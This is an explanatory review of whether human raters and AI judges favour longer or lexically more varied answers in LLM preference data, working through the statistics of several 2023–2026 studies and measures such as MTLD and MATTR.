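# Length and vocabulary-diversity bias in human preference data: experimental artefact or general property of raters?

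## What are length bias and vocabulary-diversity bias, and why is their source disputed?

Length bias is a tendency to judge the longer of two texts as better when the extra length does not improve it. Vocabulary-diversity bias is a tendency to favour the text with more different words when the variety does not improve it. Both matter in research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train and compare these programs using records of which answers people preferred. If these people favour long answers, the programs can learn to write them. Researchers disagree about how strong the two biases are, and about whether they are general to people or come from the design of particular experiments.

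### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Preference data record which AI answers raters chose or how they scored them. Developers collect such data in two main ways. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to one prompt (the user's question or request) and picks the better one. In a rating, the rater scores a single answer on a scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used both methods in *Peering Through Preferences*. Their raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of answers, with "equal" as a third option. The instructions listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as criteria and left room for the rater's own judgment.

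The form of the question also varies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers often reduce these grades to a win or loss before training. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one. Developers tend to discard ties. Bansal and colleagues, for example, removed every "equal" verdict before training because the usual training objective can learn nothing from it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead offers a statistical model that includes the tie as a possible outcome.

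The rater may be a crowd worker, an expert, a chatbot's own user or an AI judge, which is a language model used in place of a human rater. AI judges appeal largely because they cost less. Bansal and colleagues paid about $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) valued practising lawyers' time on 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 scores at about $48,500. Both human and AI raters make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating their choices as ground truth, because raters judge under time pressure and ambiguity and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

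Developers then train a reward model on the preference data to predict which answer raters would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for comparisons of this kind, the difference between two such numbers fixes the probability of a choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so if raters chose longer answers more often, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length will fit their choices better.

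Using a reward model can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a consistent one. A simple way to use such a model is to sample several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100. An accurate reward model will score the longer answer slightly higher, so selecting the highest score will pick it every time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite earlier work in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. Lambert also lists verbosity among the biases that can pass from raters to the final model, but says developers can detect and reduce it more easily than biases such as a preference for flattery.

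### Three quantities that look alike

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A two-sentence answer tells them to blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with detergent, and wash it as usual. A six-sentence answer contains the same two sentences and four more.

In one version, the four extra sentences help by warning against rubbing, suggesting a test on a hidden seam, giving a soaking time, and telling the reader to keep the shirt out of the dryer until the mark has gone. In another, they are padding, meaning text that adds no information. They say that wine stains are annoying, that they happen to everyone, that cotton is a popular fabric, and that there is no need to panic.

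A researcher who has only word counts and choices cannot tell these cases apart, because the longer answer won in both. The researcher can observe only the length association, meaning that chosen or higher-scored answers tend to be longer, whatever the cause. To separate the two effects behind it, the researcher would have to measure how many more choices an answer wins through length that adds useful content and how many more it wins through padding. Only the second effect is plainly a bias, since the rater is rewarding text that gives the reader nothing.

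In the human preference dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Even this small gap could consist of useful words or filler, and the averages can't distinguish the two. Measures of vocabulary have the same problem, and they can also depend on length. Four extra sentences nearly always add new words, useful or not, so both six-sentence answers would have a higher unique-word count (the number of different words) than the short one. An apparent preference for varied vocabulary may therefore just reflect the association with length, unless the measure of variety allows for length.

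Researchers disagree about whether to call the effect of useful length bias or quality. Yang and colleagues give the case for quality, pointing out that in legal work it often consists of attention to edge cases and detail, which may require more words. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer experimental support, with GPT-4 as the judge. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. But answers pasted three times over lost to the originals, as did answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail, so GPT-4 was not rewarding length alone. However, triple repetition is unusually obvious padding, and the experiment tested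 GPT-4, not people.

The case against starts with answers that contain more but are no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer without a matching gain in safety-critical quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) treats even a preference for the more informative answer as a bias, because that answer can be wrong. Its AI judges, which compared answers about images, were more than 65% accurate when informativeness was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than random guessing when it was misleading in half.

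Hu and colleagues take both positions. They count information as part of quality, but they also propose a benchmark that compares only answers of similar length, so that length cannot distort the result. The disagreement is largely about the criterion. Choosing the long reply about the shirt is right if the rater was asked for the most complete answer, but wrong if the rater was asked for the quickest usable instruction. Length bias is therefore best defined relative to a stated criterion, as the part of the association between length and preference that remains when the extra length does not make the answer better by that criterion. If nobody stated a criterion, it remains unsettled whether the effect of useful length counts as bias.

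Whether the association is called bias matters in practice, because a developer who treats the whole association as bias will try to remove all of it. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which two such corrections lowered the overall accuracy of reward models and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. In their own experiment, they trained a small language model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They tested one language model with one reward model, so the size of the drop may be different for other models.

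### The length slope and the missing variable

A simple model puts the distinction into symbols:

logit P(A chosen) = b·(length of A − length of B) + c·(quality of A − quality of B)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The coefficient b, the length slope, is the change in the log-odds of choosing an answer for each unit of length it has over its rival. The coefficient c measures how strongly raters respond to quality. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with b·length + c·quality in place of the reward r. If the unit of length is 100 words and b is 0.2, an answer that is 100 words longer than an equally good rival wins about 55% of the time.

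Most preference datasets allow a researcher to count words but contain no independent measure of quality. The temptation is to drop the second term and estimate b from lengths alone. Suppose, though, that longer answers in the dataset tend to be better, by d points of quality per 100 words:

quality of A − quality of B = d·(length of A − length of B) + remainder

Here the remainder stands for differences in quality that have nothing to do with length. Substituting this into the model gives

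logit P(A chosen) = (b + c·d)·(length of A − length of B) + c·remainder

A researcher who leaves quality out therefore estimates something close to b + c·d and may mistake it for b. (The formula is approximate because, in a logistic model, the unrecorded remainder also pulls the estimate somewhat towards zero.) For example, if raters respond only to quality, then b = 0. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the estimated slope is still about 0.4, and the answer with 100 extra words wins about 60% of the time, which looks like a length bias.

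Adding a quality score helps only to the extent that the score is accurate. A noisy score leaves part of c·d in the slope. A score from a rater who favors long answers shrinks the slope too much, because it includes some of the bias as quality. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that coefficients of this kind describe associations. Interpreting them as causal effects requires an intervention, or assumptions that preference data cannot justify.

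In one such intervention, Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers picked the document with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, but intended quality was strongly correlated with length. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to reverse which document was longer, and had returning lawyers judge the altered pairs. If being longer helps the best documents as much as being shorter hurts them, about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, because a weaker document that grows longer may also cover more, in which case the 66% reflects useful additions as well as padding.

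### The dispute and its candidate explanations

Various studies report that raters favour longer answers, and some add that raters favour answers with more different words. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference of either kind between preferred and unpreferred answers in their own data. Differences in experimental setup could explain the conflict, but studies differ in several parts of their setup, and a further possibility is that the tendency is real and general after all. The candidate explanations are these:

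- Some writers may have taken findings about AI judges for findings about people. The two can differ: in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases.
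- The statistic may hide or reveal the effect. If the longer answer wins nine pairs by 10 words each and loses a tenth by 90, chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, although the longer one won 90% of the time.
- The task may matter, since extra words are worth more in a legal memorandum than in a reply to a request for a date.
- The way researchers build the pairs may leave length little room to act. With a slope of 0.2 per 100 words, a 10-word difference moves the expected share of choices only from 50% to 50.5%.
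- Raters and their instructions differ. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, notes that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and may rely on length or formatting. Paid experts with written criteria work under other conditions.
- People may have a general tendency to take length or rich vocabulary as a sign of quality. It should then also appear when they judge texts that have nothing to do with AI.

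The last explanation is compatible with all the others. An artefact is a result that the design of a study produces, and a design can act on a tendency that already exists. Imagine one group of raters with a real but modest length slope, b = 0.2, and with c = 0.5 as before. Three researchers give them three different sets of answers and estimate the slope from lengths alone:

| Answers in the dataset | d (quality points per 100 words) | Estimated slope, b + c·d | Wins for an answer 100 words longer |
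|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are better | 0.8 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Length and quality are unrelated | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Longer answers are worse | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |

A researcher using the first dataset would report a slope three times the true one, while a researcher using the third would report no length association, even though the raters are the same. A null result is therefore weak evidence that raters are indifferent to length, and a strong association is weak evidence that they reward padding. Estimating b with quality held fixed, across different raters and tasks, would separate the two positions. If b is close to zero everywhere, the reported bias is an artefact. If it is positive everywhere but varies in size, the tendency is general, but how much of it shows up in a given study still depends on the setup.

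## What did the conflicting studies of 2023 find?

Of the three 2023 papers central to the dispute, two reported a preference for longer answers, while Bansal and colleagues found none in their data. Most of the evidence for the preference came from AI judges, so the papers' findings about human raters conflict less than they seem to.

### The repeated-list test

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether a language model could replace people in comparing chatbots. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for bias as judges, and called length bias in an AI judge "verbosity bias".

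The test used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased items went in front of the original ones, so a list of five became a list of ten. Each judge compared the padded answer with the original. Since both had the same content, a judge that preferred the padded one was rewarding padding.

One example uses a question about the central dogma of molecular biology, which describes how genetic information passes from DNA to RNA and then to proteins. The original answer lists two processes, transcription and translation. The padded answer lists each of them twice, in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer, and GPT-3.5's stated reason was that this answer was more comprehensive. GPT-4 preferred the original because the other answer was redundant.

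GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 detected exact copies but usually failed to discount paraphrases. The default prompt included instructions not to be influenced by length and to consider depth and level of detail, which a judge might confuse with the number of items on a list. The sample of 23 answers is small, so GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28%, but the difference between GPT-4 and the other two judges is far too large to be due to chance.

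Only AI judges rated the padded lists, so this finding is not evidence about human raters. Zheng and colleagues did collect about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and many more from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. But these people compared ordinary answers from different chatbots, and the researchers used their votes to check how often AI judges agreed with people.

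That agreement doesn't show that the finding applies to people either. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Two of these judges nearly always preferred the padded list and the third rarely did, yet all three matched people about equally well on ordinary answers. People could therefore respond to a padded list like either kind of judge.

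*InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing evaluations, reports a strong correlation between answer length and win rate among the human raters of MT-bench. However, the answers came from six models of very different ability, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. If the more capable models also wrote longer answers, the correlation would appear even among raters who cared only about quality.

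More recent tests suggest that the result doesn't hold for AI judges in general. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model and two others favoured expanded versions of answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. Claude leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was truncated, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-bench, but it used one set of instructions and one measure of length.

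### GPT-4's choices and the human labels

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that the repeated-list test covered only lists and did not compare AI judges with people. They ran one experiment with GPT-4 alone and another that compared GPT-4's choices with existing human labels.

The GPT-4 experiment used three creative prompts from MT-bench: a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, wrote 100 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw unless it gave the same verdict both times. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. For the smartphone post, its verdicts varied widely when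 the two answers were close in length.

Saito and colleagues did not conclude from this that GPT-4 was biased, because Vicuna's longer answers might have been better. They chose creative prompts partly because answers to other kinds of prompt varied too little in length to reveal a preference. Their result therefore comes from prompts where a preference for length is easiest to see.

The human labels came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two versions of a conversation with an AI assistant. When Saito and colleagues plotted these choices against the difference in length, they found that people tended to choose the longer version. This is the paper's only direct evidence about people, and it again shows only an association with length. The dataset has one human verdict per pair and no separate measure of quality, so people could have preferred the longer versions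 entirely for their useful content.

They then asked GPT-4 which assistant in each pair was more helpful. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer version and often disagreed with people who had chosen the shorter one. To put a number on this, they defined the verbosity bias of a judge as

P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

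The verbosity bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. This measure cannot establish that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do, although Saito and colleagues took GPT-4's score as a sign that it does. Suppose that Ann and Ben each pick the longer answer 65% of the time, independently. Ben then disagrees with Ann 65% of the time when she picks the shorter answer and 35% of the time when she picks the longer one. His verbosity bias is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, close to GPT-4's, although he and Ann favour longer answers equally.

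The same thing happens with any two raters who favour longer answers equally often and sometimes disagree. The positive scores could therefore mean that people and GPT-4 have the same preference for length, or that GPT-4's is stronger. To find out which, a researcher has to compare how often each picks the longer answer, as some later studies did.

### The study that found no preference

Bansal and colleagues did not set out to study length. They wanted to know whether scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs lead to the same preferences, and they checked length and vocabulary along the way because earlier work had reported that AI judges favour long answers. (The claim about vocabulary has a similar origin: in the same year, Yizhong Wang and colleagues linked GPT-4's verdicts to the number of unique tokens in an answer.)

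The study used about 5,200 instructions. About 4,000 came from Dolly, a set of prompts written by people, and 252 came from a set written by experts. The remaining 1,000 covered 100 language tasks, such as writing a question about a given scenario. Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, wrote five answers to each instruction, each capped at 128 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged most of the possible pairs of answers, of which there were ten per instruction.

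For the human part, the researchers drew 500 of these pairs at random and also split them into 1,000 single answers. They recruited 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, after a qualification round, and paid them $18 an hour. Thirteen workers compared pairs and the other thirteen scored single answers. Four workers judged each item, which gave 2,000 choices and 4,000 scores. The workers' guidelines listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as criteria, but not detail or completeness. The tie option was labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)".

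The preferred and unpreferred answers both averaged 49.5 words, with 37.8 and 37.7 unique words respectively. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferred answers were slightly shorter than its unpreferred ones (49.0 words against 50.2) and had slightly fewer unique words (37.8 against 38.0).

The averages for the single answers, grouped by score, look like this:

| Score | Words, human raters | Words, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Unique words, human raters | Unique words, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
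|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.4 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 48.9 | 41.5 | 36.6 | 31.4 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 35.7 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that scores do not rise with length or the number of unique words, whether the judge is a person or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human data support this conclusion. Answers scored 7 were on average only three words longer than answers scored 2, and were shorter than answers scored 3. Length varied more with GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores. Its lowest-scored answers averaged 32 words and its highest-scored about 47, but low scores were rare, so the averages for them are less certain.

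The scores are also a less sensitive test than the comparisons because they mix answers to different instructions. A 10-word answer may deserve a 7 if the question asked for a date, while a 90-word story may deserve a 4. Such differences can hide a preference that would show up when raters compare two answers to the same instruction.

GPT-3.5 preferred nearly every padded list in the repeated-list test of Zheng and colleagues, but showed no preference for longer answers in the comparisons of Bansal and colleagues. The two studies gave it different instructions and may have used different versions of it. Still, the results suggest that much the same judge can seem strongly biased in one setup and unbiased in another, which is the explanation Bansal and colleagues propose for the conflict.

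### Scores and choices that disagree

The main finding of the paper also affects how much weight its result on length can bear. Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat a rival with a 4, and checked them against the direct choices. The two disagreed in about 58% of cases. (In the paper's detailed table the figure is 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people, while its introduction has these the other way round.)

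When the human scores and direct choices disagreed, one of them was usually a tie. Workers who compared pairs called 30.9% of them equal, and the scores produced a tie in 40.8%. The scores favoured one answer and the direct choices the other in only about 14% of pairs. But the scores and choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not much higher than the roughly 33% expected by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win.

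Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers rather than from the form of the question. The result varied little with which three of the four workers the researchers counted, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across four random selections. In a further test, they asked for scores on both answers side by side, and these still disagreed with the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons.

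Bansal and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between scores and choices to pairs of answers that are similar in quality. The two answers' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when scores and choices favoured the same answer, and 1.28 points when they favoured opposite answers. When two answers are close, a worker's verdict may depend on which feature the worker happens to notice.

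In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer had about 30 words and the other about 60, and neither contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring". The workers who scored the answers separately gave the shorter one a 4 and the longer one a 2, and two of them noted that the longer one broke the word limit. This is a single pair from a small set with written explanations, but it shows how asking workers to compare answers instead of scoring them separately could change whether length helps an answer.

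The low agreement weakens the null result. If many choices were close to arbitrary, a real preference for length would have affected fewer of them, and the average lengths would have differed less than with more consistent raters.

### How the researchers explained the conflict

In a February 2024 revision of their ICLR 2024 paper, Bansal and colleagues write that their result "does not imply that humans do not prefer longer responses, in general". They describe two differences in setup that might explain why others found such a preference.

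One explanation is that the repeated-list test deliberately added text to an answer, while their own study compared two ordinary answers. The setups do differ in this way, but only AI judges saw the padded lists, so the difference cannot explain a conflict between two groups of people. The revised paper makes this easy to miss because it says that "the annotators" preferred the padded answer, and elsewhere it uses that word for both people and models.

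The other difference is the task. In the study by Saito and colleagues, only GPT-4 judged creative writing, while the human choices, taken from HH-RLHF, were about conversations on many subjects. Bansal and colleagues describe that study as one of humans and AI on creative writing, and contrast it with their own broad range of instructions. That contrast does not distinguish the two studies' human raters either.

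The conflict over human raters is thus between two datasets. Longer answers tended to win in HH-RLHF but not in the 500 Alpaca pairs. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions, models and length limits, and comparing them cannot alone show which of these differences mattered.

### How large a preference could the null result have missed?

We can calculate how strong a length preference the Alpaca data rule out even without explaining the difference. If we leave quality out of the model from the previous section, the log-odds of choosing answer A are b·D, where D is how many more words A has than B. For a small slope b, the probability of choosing A is about 1/2 + b·D/4.

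If the rater chooses A, the preferred answer is D words longer than the unpreferred one. If the rater chooses B, it is D words shorter. The expected gap for one pair is therefore

D·P(A chosen) − D·P(B chosen) ≈ b·D²/2

Now take the average over many pairs. If the differences D have a standard deviation of s and average out at zero, then D² averages s², and the expected gap between preferred and unpreferred answers is

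gap ≈ b·s²/2

Bansal and colleagues do not report s, though others may be able to calculate it from their released dataset, *sparse feedback*. If s is 30 words, the modest preference from the previous section's example, a slope of 0.2 per 100 words, would produce a gap of only 0.002 × 30² / 2 = 0.9 words.

Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. The 95% margin of error for the average gap is about 1.96·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of independent comparisons. Bansal and colleagues base their averages on 1,800 comparisons but don't explain how this number relates to the 2,000 choices they collected. With n = 1,800, the margin is 1.4 words.

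But the comparisons are not all independent. Four workers judged each pair, so all four saw the same differences in length and quality. If the better answer in a pair is also the longer one, all four are likely to choose it. If the four always agreed, there would be only 500 independent comparisons, and the margin would grow to 2.6 words. The right margin is probably between that and the earlier figure.

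The observed gap was zero, so the data rule out only slopes that would produce a gap larger than the margin. With s = 30, the largest slope that remains possible is 0.31 per 100 words if n = 1,800, and 0.58 if n = 500. An answer 50 words longer than its rival could then win 54% or 57% of the time without the study detecting it. The table gives the same limit for other values of s:

| Assumed s (words) | Limit if 1,800 comparisons are independent | Limit if only 500 are |
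|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 61% |
| 30 | 54% | 57% |
| 40 | 53% | 55% |

A larger preference can go unnoticed when the answers in a pair differ less in length. A value of s far above 40 is unlikely, because 128 tokens are about 95 English words. If lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 95 words, and answers to the same instruction were no more similar in length than answers to different instructions, s would be about 39. In practice, answers to the same instruction tend to have similar lengths, which makes s smaller.

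The null result therefore does not rule out a preference that would matter in training, because selection by a reward model can amplify even a slight preference.

These data do rule out a strong preference for longer answers. Suppose raters had chosen the longer answer 60% of the time, regardless of how much longer it was. With s = 30 and normally distributed length differences, the preferred answers would have been nearly five words longer on average, which is well outside either margin. These workers showed nothing like GPT-4's near-certain choice of the much longer answer in the experiment by Saito and colleagues.

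The gap of 0.1 unique words is also too small to distinguish from zero. It adds little evidence beyond the result on length, because unique-word counts rise with length.

All these limits concern the combined effect of length and whatever varies with it. The cap on length could have made some of the longest answers worse. In one published example, a summary of an article about the video game series *Age of Empires* breaks off mid-date, apparently because Alpaca reached the cap. If raters marked down such unfinished answers, they would have penalised the longest ones, which could have cancelled out a preference for length.

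## Is a preference for varied vocabulary separate from a preference for length?

Researchers have barely tested whether people prefer varied vocabulary independently of length. The 2023 evidence for a vocabulary preference came from an AI judge and rested on a count of unique words, which rises with length. In a 2026 analysis of votes on a French chatbot-comparison site, people chose answers with more varied vocabulary slightly more often, even after allowing for length, but the analysis can't show that the variety caused their choices.

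### A judge that only counts unique words

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) studied which training data turn a language model into a good assistant. They trained models of several sizes on 12 public datasets and on mixtures of them, then tested the models in several ways. In one test, AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

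The win rates of the models with 13 billion parameters ranged from 3.2% to 70.5% and correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in each model's answers. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but rose and fell with them, and a straight line fitted to the two explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates (R² = 0.91). Wang and colleagues concluded that the number of unique tokens is a key preference of GPT-4, though not the only one.

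They did not separate a preference for varied vocabulary from one for length, and they describe GPT-4 as biased towards "long, diverse generations". Length alone predicts the win rates nearly as well. In their tables, the average answer length in each of the 12 training datasets correlates at 0.91 with the win rate of the 13-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset. The three datasets with the longest answers produced the three highest win rates.

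None of this evidence concerns human raters. Wang and colleagues did run a human evaluation, in which 18 researchers and students compared answers from three pairs of models on 332 instructions. The raters chose the more helpful answer or called a tie, and marked whether each answer was acceptable. But the paper doesn't relate their judgments to unique tokens or length.

One human result suggests that the raters and GPT-4 valued different things. GPT-4 gave a win rate of 48.6% to a small model whose training data included answers written by chatbots, and 43.4% to a much larger model trained only on data from human-authored collections. The human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. However, they were told to reject answers with errors or repetition, while GPT-4 was asked which of two answers was better.

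### From models to single choices

Even for GPT-4, a correlation across models says little about single choices. Suppose four models answer many instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The reference answers are all 100 words long, and each of the four models also writes answers of a fixed length:

| Model | Words per answer | Model's win rate | How often the longer answer wins |
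|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 46% | 54% |
| B | 80 | 48% | 52% |
| C | 120 | 52% | 52% |
| D | 140 | 54% | 54% |

The four win rates lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against length, so R² is 1. But the longer answer wins only 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. R² measures how closely the averages follow a line, even if the line is almost flat. Each average also covers hundreds of comparisons, which removes most of the noise in individual choices.

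The win rates in the study by Wang and colleagues varied far more than this, so GPT-4's choices were not close to random. But the models that wrote longer answers may simply have been better, as may also be true of the six models in MT-bench.

Similar win rates also don't mean that two judges choose the same answers. If the dummy and GPT-4 each pick a model's answer in 60% of its comparisons, but choose independently, they agree on only 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To find out whether vocabulary affects a choice, a researcher has to compare the two answers in each pair and control for which models wrote them.

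### Why longer answers have more unique words

As a text grows, new words keep appearing, but more and more slowly, because writers reuse the words they have already used. Heaps' law describes this pattern. In the form given in *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), it is approximately

V = K·n^β

where n is the number of words in the text, V is the number of different words, and K and β are constants that depend on the language and the text, with β between 0 and 1.

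We can apply this to the answers that Bansal and colleagues collected, which averaged 49.5 words, 37.8 of them unique. The type-token ratio (unique words divided by total words) is therefore 0.76. We assume a β of 0.8, which is above the 0.4 to 0.6 usually found in large collections of English text, because β is higher in short texts, where few words repeat. Text written by AI may also have a different β. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) reports values above 0.70 for scientific abstracts written by a family of small language models.

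Doubling the length then multiplies the number of unique words by 2^0.8, or about 1.74:

| | Original length | Double length |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 49.5 | 99 |
| Unique words | 37.8 | 66 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.76 | 0.66 |

If raters chose the longer answer purely because it was longer, a researcher who counted unique words would conclude that they like varied vocabulary, since the chosen answers would have 66 unique words and the rejected ones 38. A researcher who used the type-token ratio would conclude that they like repetitive vocabulary. The same dataset can therefore show a "diversity bias" in either direction, even when raters pay no attention to vocabulary.

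In an answer of about 50 words, each extra word adds about 0.6 unique words. Raters who respond only to length, with a slope of 0.2 per 100 words, would therefore appear to have a slope of about 0.33 per 100 unique words if the researcher measured only unique words.

In the human scores that Bansal and colleagues collected, the ratio of average unique words to average words is slightly higher for answers with higher scores. It is 0.74 to 0.75 for answers scored 2 to 4, and 0.77 for answers scored 5 to 7. Answers in the two groups were about equally long, so Heaps' law doesn't explain the gap. But the gap amounts to only about one unique word per answer, and low scores were rare. The raters may have liked variety, or they may have marked down answers in which Alpaca repeated itself. In the direct comparisons, the ratio was 0.76 for both preferred and unpreferred answers.

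### Measuring variety at a fixed length

Linguists have developed measures of variety that depend much less on length. One of them is MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", which works like this:

1. Go through the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio at each word.
2. When the ratio falls below 0.72, count one segment and start again from the next word, as if the text began there.
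3. At the end, count the leftover words as part of a segment, equal to (1 − their ratio) / (1 − 0.72).
4. Divide the number of words in the text by the number of segments.
5. Repeat the procedure from the last word to the first, and average the two results.

Suppose the ratio in a 100-word answer falls below 0.72 at word 42 and, after the restart, again at word 80. The last 20 words include 18 different ones, a ratio of 0.9, so they count as 0.1 / 0.28 = 0.36 of a segment. The forward result is 100 / 2.36, or about 42, so the text runs for about 42 words on average before its variety drops to the threshold. A longer text written in the same way would have more segments of about the same length, so the result would barely change.

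The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, is simpler. It takes the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages them. Every ratio covers the same number of words, so the length of the whole text has little effect on the result. But the text must fill at least one window, and many of the answers in the study by Bansal and colleagues were shorter than 50 words.

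MTLD and MATTR measure only local variety, so a high score does not rule out padding. If someone pastes a 300-word answer twice, the number of unique words stays the same and the ordinary type-token ratio halves, but MTLD and MATTR hardly change, because few segments or windows contain both copies of a sentence.

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro and Maloney, 2025) compared texts by four ChatGPT models with texts by 240 people. ChatGPT-4.5's texts had higher lexical diversity than those of the older models, although they contained fewer tokens. Researchers can therefore find or produce answers with more varied vocabulary that are not longer.

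### Votes on the French comparison site

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site. Their main analysis of vocabulary covers 127,092 votes in which a user picked a winner between answers from two of 116 chatbots. They used a Bradley–Terry model with a term for each chatbot, to separate its general popularity from the effect of its style. They also included the differences between the two answers in 13 features, including length, bold text, sentence length and MATTR.

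The table shows the change in the odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation of the difference on a given measure. The last column converts this into a win rate for two answers that would otherwise each win half the time:

| Measure | Change in odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| MTLD, in place of MATTR | +12.7% | 53.0% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
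| Ordinary type-token ratio | −26.3% | 42.4% |

MATTR was nearly unrelated to length in these answers (a rank correlation of 0.05), so length does not explain its association with winning. The ordinary ratio and MATTR give opposite results, much as in the Heaps' law example. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating the ordinary ratio as a sign of variety, because it automatically falls as an answer gets longer.

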